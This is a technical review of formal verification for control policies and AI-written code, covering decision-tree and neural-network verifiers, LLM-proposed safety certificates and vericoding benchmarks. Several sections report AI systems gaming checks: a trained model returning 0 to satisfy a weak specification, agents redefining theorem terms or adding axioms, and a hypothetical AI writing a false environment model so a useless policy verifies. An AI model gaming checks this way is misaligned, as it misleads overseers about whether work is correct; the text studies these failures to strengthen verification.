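A verifier can also check a decision tree by following whole sets of states instead of looking for an invariant. It starts with a box containing all the starting states, cuts the box wherever a threshold in the tree passes through it, applies the tree's action to each piece, and computes a region that is sure to contain the result. Each test in the tree compares one number with a constant, so the pieces are also boxes. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023)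 uses this structure to verify a 177-node tree that steers a simulated quadcopter along a corridor, in under seven minutes. An earlier team that verified the neural network behind the tree had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes.

This method also covers the time between steps. A quadcopter could be inside its corridor every time the policy acts but briefly leave it in between. A proof that covers only the steps, as the pendulum and Duffing proofs do, would not rule this out.

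The gain comes from software that exploits the program's form. When Schilling and colleagues gave the same problems to a general tool for systems that mix continuous motion with switching, the tool stalled the first time it had to split a set in two. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) likewise replaced general SMT queries with a reasoning tool built for ensembles, which are policies made of many trees.

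### How many variables a barrier can have

Zhu and colleagues varied the highest degree allowed in the barrier and measured the effect on three systems. The table gives the verification time, with the number of coefficients in a polynomial of that degree in brackets.

| System | Variables | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | none within 2 hours (6) | 22.6 s (15) | 23.6 s (45) |
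| Self-driving car | 4 | none within 2 hours (15) | 24 s (70) | 25.1 s (495) |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 172.9 s (153) | 540.2 s (4,845) | none within 2 hours (735,471) |

A polynomial of degree two can describe only simple shapes such as ellipses. For the pendulum and the car, the solver found no invariant with such a simple shape. A higher degree allows more complicated shapes, but with 16 variables, each increase in degree adds many more coefficients.

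The platoon's program is a single linear formula, as short as the pendulum's. Its proof takes a lot of computation because the environment has many variables, and simplifying the program cannot reduce their number.

### Are programs verifiable as such?

A program can control a system well and still be hard to prove safe, although people who favour programs often assume that code is verifiable. Cart-pole is a good test because decision trees master it easily, yet Bastani and colleagues' safety proof covered only the first ten steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tried to prove six tree policies safe for 200 steps. All six had nearly perfect scores, and three were produced by VIPER. They proved all six safe for the first ten steps but none for the full 200, and for one tree the proof reached only 27 steps.

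The verifier ran out of memory on some of the trees. A box of possible states can split into as many pieces as the tree has leaves, and every piece can split again at the next step, so a tree with ten leaves can produce up to 10³⁰ pieces in 30 steps. Schilling and colleagues found that the amount of computation depends less on the size of a tree than on how often the set of possible states straddles one of its thresholds. They proved that a five-node cart-pole tree keeps the pole up forever. A preliminary attempt failed on the harder task, in which the pole starts out hanging down.

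Other trees really were unsafe, and König and colleagues found failing runs for two of them. For one, only 12 of 100 million sampled starts led to a failure within 200 steps, so an ordinary test of a thousand runs would almost certainly have missed these failures.

The next experiments used the verifier's failures for training. The method takes a region where the proof fails, traces it back to earlier states, and starts half of the new training runs from those states. On cart-pole, the average proof covered at least 92.7 steps, up from 63.8, but most attempts ended when the verifier ran out of memory, and the average score fell from 496 to 423. The method worked much better on a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 attempts, the verifier proved that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every allowed starting position. The same training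 without the verifier's failures succeeded in 46 of 60 attempts, so most of the success came from repeated retraining and checking.

Even very short code can resist analysis when it runs in a loop. Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine (2023), in *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps*, studied loops that repeatedly update one number between 0 and 1, such as:

```
if x < 1/2 then x ← (2/3)x + 2/3
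else x ← (4/3)x − 2/3
```

Starting from 0, the loop produces 0.667, 0.222, 0.815, 0.420, 0.947, 0.595, 0.127 and so on, with no obvious pattern. In 2023 it was a longstanding open question whether any method can determine, for every two-branch loop of this kind, whether the loop ever reaches a given value. Ghahremani and colleagues found a method for loops in which no two values lead to the same next value, including this one. Mathematicians had proved in 1994 that no general method can exist for similar loops on two numbers.

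Decision-tree policies face the same barrier. Schilling and colleagues consider a very simple environment, in which the policy's action directly sets how fast each variable changes. Even there, a tree can imitate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide for every tree whether it reaches its goal safely. With a limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. No fast general method is known for any of these problems. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that deciding the safety of a single fixed policy can be just as hard, even if the policy runs quickly and the verifier can read its full description.

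These theorems apply to verifiers that must give an answer for every program, but a developer doesn't need such a verifier. Zhu and colleagues' search discards any control law for which it finds no barrier and tries another. The theorems therefore don't rule out a weaker claim, that for many tasks there is some adequate program whose proof a computer can find. The evidence for that claim comes mostly from short programs with few variables. A program with thousands of branches needs correspondingly many checks, and any inner loop generally needs its own invariant.

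### Certificates proposed by a language model

Templates limit the search for a barrier to polynomials up to some degree. A language model can suggest any formula, and a wrong suggestion does no harm as long as a sound verifier checks it. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach. GPT-5.6 Sol receives the equations and the specification, then proposes a certificate and, if needed, a control program. The software lists the conditions that the certificate must satisfy and tests them on a few thousand sampled states to weed out bad candidates. SMT solvers then get 30 seconds to check each condition. A second agent tries to prove the conditions they can't settle in Lean, without changing the statements to be proved. Any violation or unfinished proof goes back to the model, which can propose up to five candidates.

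One example has two variables, which change at the rates

```
x₁:  x₂ + u₀
x₂:  −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁
```

Runs start within 0.6 of the origin, the unsafe region is a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2), and both controls must stay between −1 and 1. The model proposed the program u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²) and a barrier equivalent to E = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The invariant is a disc of radius 1 around the origin, which contains the starting states and misses the unsafe disc. Time is continuous here, so a run can't jump over the invariant's edge, and it is enough to prove that E is falling everywhere on that edge.

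SMT solvers quickly proved the other three conditions, but the cosine defeated them on this one. Two of the four solvers don't handle cosines, a third needs limits on the variables, and the fourth ran out of time. The Lean agent succeeded on its third attempt, with an argument that a person can follow. On the edge, x₁² + x₂² = 1, and E falls at the rate

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

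The first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂², which is 1. The third is at least −0.7, because x₁x₂ is at most 0.5 in absolute value and the bracket at most 1.4. The last term can't be negative. E therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.3.

Cao and colleagues tested the system on 105 problems, most of them from published papers. It found and verified certificates for 81, including 45 of the 54 that ask for a proof of safety. It did less well at constructing an invariant set from scratch, succeeding on 7 of 13 problems. The remaining problems were about whether a system settles to a resting state. When the model had only one attempt and no feedback, the total fell to 63.

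SMT solvers and Lean complement each other as checkers. Cao and colleagues ran each one alone on the 81 successful certificates. The SMT solvers verified all 41 certificates for systems with polynomial equations, in under two seconds on average, while Lean verified 30 of them and took more than eight minutes each. Of the 40 certificates for systems with terms such as sines and cosines, Lean verified 34 and the solvers only 18.

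Five earlier tools could together handle 51 of the problems. They solved 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates passed a strict recheck. Some had left out a small region around the resting state or accepted answers within a numerical tolerance. One tool used the sums-of-squares method in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and only three of its seven certificates passed. Zhu and colleagues also used a numerical solver for their barriers and approximated the pendulum's non-polynomial terms, so an exact recheck would be worthwhile for their work too. LLM2Cert solved 40 of the 51 problems under the strict conditions, but missed two that the older tools had solved.

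LLM2Cert left 24 problems unsolved. On ten of them, the Lean agent ran out of time, and on six, LLM2Cert found no usable candidate within the limit of 40 minutes per problem. More time or a stronger model might solve some of the 24. It is harder to predict whether the approach extends to larger control programs, because the model is instructed to use a constant or linear controller wherever possible, and the benchmark contains no long programs with many branches.

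## Code written by AI together with its proof

Most control programs with proofs are still only a few lines long, but AI systems already write much longer ordinary software from a person's formal specification and prove it correct. This workflow is called vericoding, and Tegmark proposes using it to extract skills from neural networks.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use a loop to have a language model write code and its proof. The model receives a file that contains the specification and has gaps for the code and the proof. Software inserts the model's text into the gaps, scans it for known ways of bypassing the checker, and then runs the checker. Any error messages go back to the model, which gets five attempts on most tasks. The loop resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, except that a language model determines what to change based on the errors.

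Most of this work uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust, a mainstream language. Both turn the program and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver. In Lean, the AI has to construct the proof itself, and a core program called the kernel checks it.

### A short program and its proof

Suppose a controller needs the highest of several temperature readings. In simplified notation, a verified function for this is:

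```
highest(a):
    requires   a contains at least one reading
    ensures    m ≥ every reading in a
    ensures    m is one of the readings in a

    m ← a[0]
    i ← 1
    while i < length(a)
        invariant  1 ≤ i ≤ length(a)
        invariant  m ≥ each of a[0], ..., a[i−1]
        invariant  m is one of the readings in a
        if a[i] > m then m ← a[i]
        i ← i + 1
    return m
```

The "requires" line is a precondition, which the caller has to guarantee. The "ensures" lines are postconditions, which the function guarantees in return. A person writes these three lines, and the AI writes everything below them.

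The list can have any length, so the verifier can't follow every pass through the loop. The AI therefore supplies loop invariants, which are statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. They do for a loop what an inductive invariant does for a run of a control system. The verifier checks them in three steps:

1. Before the loop, m is a[0] and i is 1. The precondition ensures that a[0] exists, and m is the highest of the one reading examined so far.
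2. Suppose the invariants hold at the start of a pass. If a[i] is greater than m, then m becomes a[i], which is also greater than all the earlier readings. Otherwise m is already at least a[i]. Either way, the invariants still hold once i has increased by one.
3. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the list. The second invariant now covers every reading, and both postconditions follow.

The loop does end, because length(a) − i falls by one on every pass and can't go below zero.

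If the AI leaves out the last invariant, Dafny rejects the function even though the code is correct, because the invariants are the verifier's only source of information about m after the loop. Bursuc and colleagues found that models write code easily but have more trouble with invariants and other parts of the proof.

### Success rates since 2025

The 2025 benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 remained after quality checks. Most ask for a single function, and typical solutions take under 100 lines. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models and obtained these success rates:

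| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The widely quoted figures of 82%, 44% and 27% are the pooled ones. The Lean figures exclude 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications.

Proving code that already exists is easier. DafnyBench tests this by having a model restore the missing invariants and other proof hints in 782 Dafny programs. The best model in June 2024 succeeded on 68%. Tegmark's talk gives a later figure of 96%, which pools the successes of several models. The best single model in the 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro by returning the verifier's errors to the model for up to 20 attempts.

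They also translated 250 programming-competition problems into Dafny, each requiring both code and proof. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of them in a single attempt, while AxDafny solved 56.4%. Of the 75 programs that AxDafny verified for the easy problems, only 32 passed the competition's own tests. The other 43 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Part of the slowness came from translating Dafny into Python, but the specifications also set no limits on time or memory. A controller that acts a hundred times a second has ten milliseconds per action, and a proof that its answers are correct doesn't show that it will produce them in time.

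In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested the stages separately on 1,006 competition problems in Rust. In single attempts, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems and correct specifications for 57.2%. Given the right code and specification, it proved the code correct for only 13.8%. It completed all the stages for 6.8%.

Proof-writing has since improved greatly. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007 problems in their version of the benchmark. Their software translates the Rust code and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. For a function that reverses the digits of a number, the model found essentially the same loop invariant as the benchmark's own proof, which it had not seen.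 The change from Verus to Lean doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the model also worked in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and proved 49 of them. But the benchmark supplied the code and specifications, so this tested only proof-writing.

Larger software is harder because its parts depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 43 software repositories, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. The unproved specifications tended to depend on shared facts that the model had not discovered. The tested models were older than the one that solved VeriContest and had only 90 minutes per repository, so newer models may do considerably better.

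In five cases, an AI in the Vero tests replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, slower one. It then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. An AI that writes both the code and the proof can choose code that is easy to prove correct, much as Zhu and colleagues' search does with control laws.

### How much one has to trust

A proof checker can verify a proof without anyone reading it. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

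The trusted software in vericoding is often much larger than Metamath's 300-line checker. A Dafny proof relies on Dafny's translation into logic and on an SMT solver, a large and complicated program. Serbanuta and colleagues use Lean's kernel for the final check, but they also have to trust the translation from Rust. To test it, they ran translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the results all matched those of the original programs. This is good evidence that the translation is correct, but not a proof.

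The checker also has to check the right theorem. An AI with access to the files could change a theorem's meaning without changing its text, as Lwin (2026) describes in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*. For example, the greatest element of a set has to belong to the set and be at least as large as every other element. If the AI redefines "greatest" to mean only that the element belongs to the set, a theorem that uses the word looks the same but is far easier to prove. Lwin's software therefore compares the theorem with the original and rejects new definitions that change what its terms refer to.

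It also lists the axioms behind each proof, which are statements assumed without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and a proof that relies on others may contain a gap. On 100 theorems from software repositories, agents based on Claude Code and Codex succeeded on 93 to 100 under the benchmark's rules. When Lwin allowed only the standard axioms, they succeeded on 82 to 96. The additional failures don't necessarily mean that the AI cheated, because lemmas that the repositories themselves left unproved can also cause them.

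### Specifications that say too little

None of these checks helps if the specification is incomplete. Without the second postcondition in the temperature example, a function that returns the highest reading plus 100 is provably correct. A function that always returns the first reading is also provably correct if the first postcondition is missing.

The main objection to vericoding is that a bad program can pass the checker if the specification permits it. This is particularly serious when nobody can vouch for the AI, because the checker is supposed to make an untrusted producer safe to use. Trivial programs are also easier to prove correct than useful ones, so an AI that optimises for acceptance tends to find gaps in the specification, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The proof is valid, so the checker accepts it, and if the code is too long to read, people may not notice the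 problem until the program is in use.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small language model by rewarding it when Dafny accepted its programs, with partial credit for programs that compiled but didn't verify. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then examined the model's answers to five of the tasks and found that some had verified without solving the task. For example, the specification for a task about packing cowbells into boxes required only a result of zero or more, and the model returned 0.

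In another task, the specification already contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. That makes the task a poor training exercise, but a user would still get a correct program, so only the cowbell kind of failure is dangerous. When Tan repeated the training on tasks selected for faithful and non-trivial specifications, the reward peaked at 0.247. These tasks were also harder, so the drop doesn't show how much of the earlier reward came from exploiting gaps in the specifications.

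Experts also leave gaps in specifications. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes one in the specification of IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. The specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. When researchers disabled the code that catches duplicate requests, the system still passed verification.

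Having an AI write the specification can make it easier for faulty code to pass verification, particularly if the AI sees the code first. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this on 1,403 C programs, some of them faulty. For faulty programs, language models sometimes wrote specifications that were too weak to expose the fault, or that described what the code did instead of what the person had asked for, so the faulty code passed verification. Better prompts didn't fully solve the problem.

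### Three failure surfaces

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verified but Vacuous* that a single verification rate hides three kinds of failure, which they call surfaces. The verifier may reject the proof, it may accept a proof that isn't tied to the specification, or the proof may be tied to a specification that doesn't capture what the person wanted.

To measure how many accepted programs were tied to the specification, they reproduced an earlier vericoding system with Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of 164 simple programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition. Dafny still proves basic facts about a program without postconditions, such as that it terminates, but not that it returns the right answer.

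The model was following the earlier system's sample prompt, not looking for loopholes. That prompt contains no postconditions, only test cases that Dafny assumes to be true. The 1.9% figure is also slightly too harsh, since another 3.4% of the accepted programs had postconditions that didn't refer to a separate definition, and some of these may have been meaningful.

Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program without such a reference, but the reference may be to a poor definition. In their example, a function should return the maximum of a list, but the specification defines a correct maximum as any number that is zero or more. A function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes both the verifier and the reference check.

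Rust programs can fail hidden tests even when every component has a proof. On simple tasks, 124 of 1,080 such programs failed (11.5%). On VeriContest problems from the LeetCode website, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%). Poor specifications could explain some of these failures, but so could errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

A program can pass the tests without having a good specification. For the LeetCode problems, 1,316 programs had proofs and passed the tests, but only 535 of them also had specifications that met VeriContest's standards. The other 781 programs may be correct, but their proofs offer less assurance than they appear to.

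### Measuring the strength of a specification

Developers can test a specification as well as the code. Xie and colleagues turn postconditions into small programs and run them on deliberately wrong outputs, which a good postcondition should reject. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in VeriContest. One was for a program that should return the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition also accepted −9 and −8.

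Such tests can miss a gap, so Silva and colleagues try to prove whether a specification is strong or weak. A strong specification allows exactly one output for every permitted input, while a weak one allows more than one for some input. Their tool, DafnyCert, produces a certificate for either result.

To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert uses Dafny to prove that two calls to the function with the same input return equal outputs. The proof may use only the specification, not the code. In the temperature example, let the two outputs be m and m′. Since m′ is one of the readings and m is at least as high as every reading, m ≥ m′. By the same argument, m′ ≥ m, so the outputs are equal and the specification is strong.

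DafnyCert shows that a specification is weak by making small changes to the code until it finds a version that still verifies but gives a different output. For example, one function calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large, but its specification requires only that the answer isn't negative. For a ladder whose single rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original function returns 462. A version that always returns 0 also verifies, and running both confirms the difference.

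Silva and colleagues assembled certificates for 3,910 functions from two existing datasets, and DafnyCert produced 91.3% of the certificates automatically. They found 3,323 of the specifications (85%) to be weak, but this rate isn't typical, because the larger dataset includes by design a weak specification for every problem. Comparing the results with the datasets' own labels is more informative. The results contradicted 16.3% of the labels, some of which came from people and others from a language model. In the larger dataset's single-function files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak.

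DafnyCert can't determine whether a specification matches what the person wanted. A specification that asks for the lowest reading instead of the highest is just as strong as the correct one. A weak specification can also be right if several answers are equally acceptable.

### From functions to controllers

The specifications in these benchmarks mostly describe what a function should return for a given input, but proving a controller safe also requires a model of its environment. The benchmarks also leave out much of what controllers need. VeriContest excludes problems with floating-point numbers, the rounded decimals that most controllers use, because Verus doesn't support them. Vero lacks protocols whose specifications concern the order of events.

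Vericoding can still handle a controller if someone writes the closed loop as a program. Take the one-variable system from the hand proof, which drifts away from zero unless the policy pushes back:

```
x ← any number from −1 to 1
repeat forever
    invariant  x² ≤ 1
    u ← policy(x)
    x ← x + 0.1(x + u)
```

The last line is the environment model, which the physical system replaces in use. The loop invariant is the inductive invariant from the hand proof. It gives the policy an ordinary function specification, with precondition x² ≤ 1 and postcondition (x + 0.1(x + u))² ≤ 1. An AI can then write the policy and its proof as it would for any other function. LLM2Cert is close to this arrangement.

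DafnyCert would classify this specification as weak, since at x = 1, for example, it allows any push from −21 to −1. A safety specification should allow such a range so that the policy can choose the safe action that performs best. A developer therefore can't use strength in this sense to detect a missing safety requirement. Tests with deliberately unsafe actions, similar to Xie and colleagues' tests with wrong outputs, are better suited to that.

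An AI can also get a useless program accepted by writing an inaccurate environment model. Suppose the AI writes both the model and the policy, and the last line of the model is x ← x + 0.1u, which omits the drift. A policy that does nothing now passes, because x never changes and the invariant always holds, although the same policy is unsafe in the original system.

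## How a neural policy is certified

A requirement such as "keep x² at or below 1" applies to any policy, whether program or neural network. But a network has no loops or branches for an AI to annotate with invariants, so a verifier must work directly from the weights.

### One decision or a whole run

A verifier can check whether a neural policy picks a bad action anywhere in a given region of inputs, or whether the closed loop ever reaches an unsafe state. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls these step-wise and multi-step verification. Tools for step-wise verification are much more mature, partly because they need no model of the environment.

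One example is a robot that reads distances with a laser scanner and can drive forward, turn left or turn right. The network gives each action a score, and the robot takes the action with the highest one. When an obstacle is straight ahead, "forward" must never get the highest score, even if every reading is slightly wrong. The region of inputs is a box around the correct readings, and the verifier has to prove that at every point in the box, at least one turn scores higher than "forward".

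A policy can pass a test of each individual decision and still produce an unsafe run. In the one-variable system from the hand proof, x′ = x + 0.1(x + u), any state beyond 2 is unsafe. The policy u = −0.5x always pushes towards zero, so it passes any one-step test of direction. But the push is so weak that the closed loop is x′ = 1.05x, and a run from x = 1 becomes unsafe at the fifteenth step. A network can also fail a one-step test and still be safe, if it picks bad actions only in states that no run reaches.

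### Why even one decision is hard to verify

The hidden units in these networks are usually rectified linear units, or ReLUs. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Fixing which units are on (positive z) and which are off reduces the whole network to a linear formula. But the 440 hidden units in the pendulum network have 2⁴⁴⁰ on-off combinations. Many of them never occur, but inspecting the network isn't enough to list the ones that do.

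Marzari and colleagues note that the one-step question is NP-hard for such networks, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of difficult problems. One of these is 3-SAT, the task of determining whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every clause in a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

A ReLU network can encode any 3-SAT problem. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network's inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, so it needs a way to exclude the values in between. The function

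g(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − x

does this, because it is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and negative everywhere between them. If the sum of g over all the inputs is zero, every input must be exactly 0 or 1. The example clause becomes the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). It equals 1 for the only assignment that violates the clause (x₂ true, the others false) and 0 for the other seven. The problem has a solution exactly when some input makes both the sum of g and the sum of the clause units zero. A verifier that could always find such an input quickly, or quickly prove that none exists, could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

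NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many actual cases are easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 100 test networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 competing tools answered all 100 correctly.

### Bounding an output over a whole region

The leading tools rely on bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on a network's output over a region of inputs. The function g is a network small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the specification requires g(x) to stay above −0.6 for every x from 0 to 1. The true minimum is −0.5, at x = 0.5, so the property holds, and the task is to prove it without testing every x.

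The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Since x lies in [0, 1], 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1] and its ReLU in [0, 1]. Subtracting x gives [−1, 1]. The lower limit of −1 is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method treats the ReLU and x as independent. It combines a ReLU of 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5, with x = 1.

A better method replaces the ReLU with a straight line that is never above it. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) ≥ αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. Therefore

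g(x) ≥ α(2x − 1) − x = (2α − 1)x − α

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its minimum over the region is either −α, at x = 0, or α − 1, at x = 1. Setting the slope α to 0 or 1 gives a bound of −1, no better than the intervals. With α = 0.5, the bound is −0.5 everywhere, which is the exact minimum and proves the property.

Splitting the region at x = 0.5 also works. On the left half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so the ReLU is 0 and g(x) = −x. On the right half, the ReLU equals 2x − 1, so g(x) = x − 1. Neither half needs an approximation, and the minimum on each is −0.5.

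The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, combines both ideas. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it handles networks with many layers. The verifier starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with a line, until it has a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the network's output. Where a ReLU has a negative weight, the verifier uses a line above the ReLU instead of one below. The minimum of this linear function over a box is easy to compute. A pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. Every ReLU that can switch on or off within the region has its own α, and the verifier tunes these values by gradient ascent to raise the bound.

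If the best slopes aren't enough, the tool turns to branch-and-bound. The full procedure is:

1. Search for a counterexample by gradient descent, and stop if there is one.
2. Compute a bound over the whole region, and stop if it proves the property.
3. Otherwise split the region in two and compute a bound for each part. Set aside the parts that are proved and split the others again.
4. Stop when no unproved part remains, when a counterexample turns up or when time runs out. In the last case, the answer is "unknown".

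A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. The software usually cuts the input that has the largest product of width and influence on the bound. An image has thousands of inputs, and cutting each one even once would produce far too many parts. For networks that take images, the software can instead split on a hidden unit, with one branch for "on" and one for "off". For g, that is the same as cutting at x = 0.5. The β in the name stands for extra multipliers that work each branch's assumption into the bound.

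The competition results give a rough measure of how much the splitting contributes. The baseline tool, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and computes bounds with tuned slopes but never splits. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982.

Some tools compute where a network fails, not just whether it does, so developers can collect more training data there. Computing the failing region exactly is even harder than getting a yes-or-no answer. On one aircraft collision-avoidance task in the survey by Marzari and colleagues, the exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found about 90% of the failing region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%, but it doesn't give a strict guarantee.

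### Putting the closed loop into one expression

Bound propagation works on any function made of steps with known linear bounds, including products, sines and divisions, not just neural networks. Li and colleagues use it to verify closed loops by combining the policy, the environment model and a certificate into a single function of the state, then bounding that function to check its sign.

One type of certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at a resting state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. It proves that runs settle toward the resting state, while a barrier function proves that they avoid unsafe states. Both functions can be neural networks.

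The one-variable system shows how the pieces fit together. Let the policy be the network π(x) = 3ReLU(−x) − 3ReLU(x), which computes −3x, and let V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes the distance from zero. The change in V over one step is

F(x) = V(1.1x + 0.1π(x)) − V(x)

F is an ordinary ReLU network with one input and one output, and the verifier has to prove that it is negative. For x between 0.5 and 1, no unit changes sign, so linear bounds give F(x) = 0.8x − x = −0.2x, which is at most −0.1. Plain intervals fail here because they place the next state between 0.25 and 0.95 and V(x) between 0.5 and 1, which allows F to be as high as 0.45.

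The question about runs of unlimited length is now a question about one step, which a network verifier can answer. The earlier test of the weak policy u = −0.5x did not achieve this reduction because it checked only the direction of the push, while F also includes the environment's response.

Verifiers work on boxes, but the states from which a policy is safe rarely form a box. Requiring V to fall throughout a box B would often fail even with a valid certificate. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier prove that every state x in B satisfies at least one of two conditions:

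- V(x) ≥ ρ, for a fixed limit ρ.
- The next state is also in B, and its V is at most (1 − κ)V(x), for a fixed κ between 0 and 1.

States at or above the limit pass automatically. A run that starts below the limit stays in the box and below the limit, and V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step. The states below the limit therefore form an invariant set, and if none of them is unsafe, the proof also establishes safety.

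F is zero at the resting state and so close to zero nearby that even a slightly loose bound cannot prove it is negative. Developers therefore either allow a small tolerance or leave out a small region around the resting state. If they leave out a region, the proof can show that runs enter it and stay there, which is usually enough for safety, but not that they settle at a single point.

In continuous time, the condition concerns V's rate of change, which depends on the gradient of the network that computes V. The software adds the gradient calculation to the expression and bounds it the same way as the rest.

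A verifier can also work without a certificate by tracking boxes of states from step to step, as with decision trees. This usually covers only a limited number of steps, and the errors build up. With the policy −3x, states between −1 and 1 move to between −0.8 and 0.8, but plain intervals give −1.4 to 1.4. After three steps the box extends past the unsafe limit of 2, although every run is moving towards zero. Linear bounds are exact in this example, but for most networks they leave some error at each step. Marzari and colleagues identify this buildup of error as the method's main weakness.

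### Training a network so that a proof exists

A developer can train the policy first and then look for a certificate, but that policy may not have one. The alternative is to train both together, so that each adapts to the other.

Counterexample-guided training searches for states that violate the certificate's conditions and adds them to the training data. According to Li and colleagues, this method tends to require carefully chosen starting weights, and the resulting network may be hard to verify even if it is correct.

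Certified training uses the verifier's bounds instead of individual states. These bounds are differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the network's weights to improve them. Suppose the one-variable system starts with the weak policy u = −kx, where k = 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, the change in V is

F(x) = 0.1(1 − k)x

The upper bound on F is 0.05, at x = 1, so the condition fails. Raising k slightly lowers the bound by a tenth as much, so gradient descent raises k without anyone having to find a failing run. Once k exceeds 1, the bound is negative and the condition holds for every state in the box.

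For larger problems, the method divides the state space into boxes, adds up the violations that the bounds allow, and splits any box further if training makes no progress there. A network that behaves well but has loose bounds still has a high loss, so training also favours networks that are easy to verify. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, certified training produced a network that was five times faster to verify than one from counterexample-guided training.

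Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, apply the idea to systems with random disturbances, where a developer can usually prove only that the agent is safe with a certain probability. Their certificate V has to meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least β at every unsafe state.
- On average, V falls wherever the system is neither in an unsafe state nor at its goal.

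A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and tends to fall has at most a 1/β chance of ever reaching β. The probability of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state is therefore at least 1 − 1/β. With β = 20, this bound is 95%.

When the training loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid and needs no separate verification. Kong and colleagues trained a neural controller and a certificate together for four systems and obtained the 95% guarantee for each. All the simulated runs succeeded. One system was a model of the XV-15, a NASA aircraft whose rotors tilt forward after take-off. The controller had to take it safely from near-hover to forward flight. The model has only three state variables, but training needed 167,411 boxes and took about 23 hours.

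### What the tools could verify in 2026

VNN-COMP measures progress on one-step problems. Its main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample. α,β-CROWN came first with 3,164 solved (94%). Vibecheck came second with 3,108 (92%). Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT came third with 2,679 (79%).

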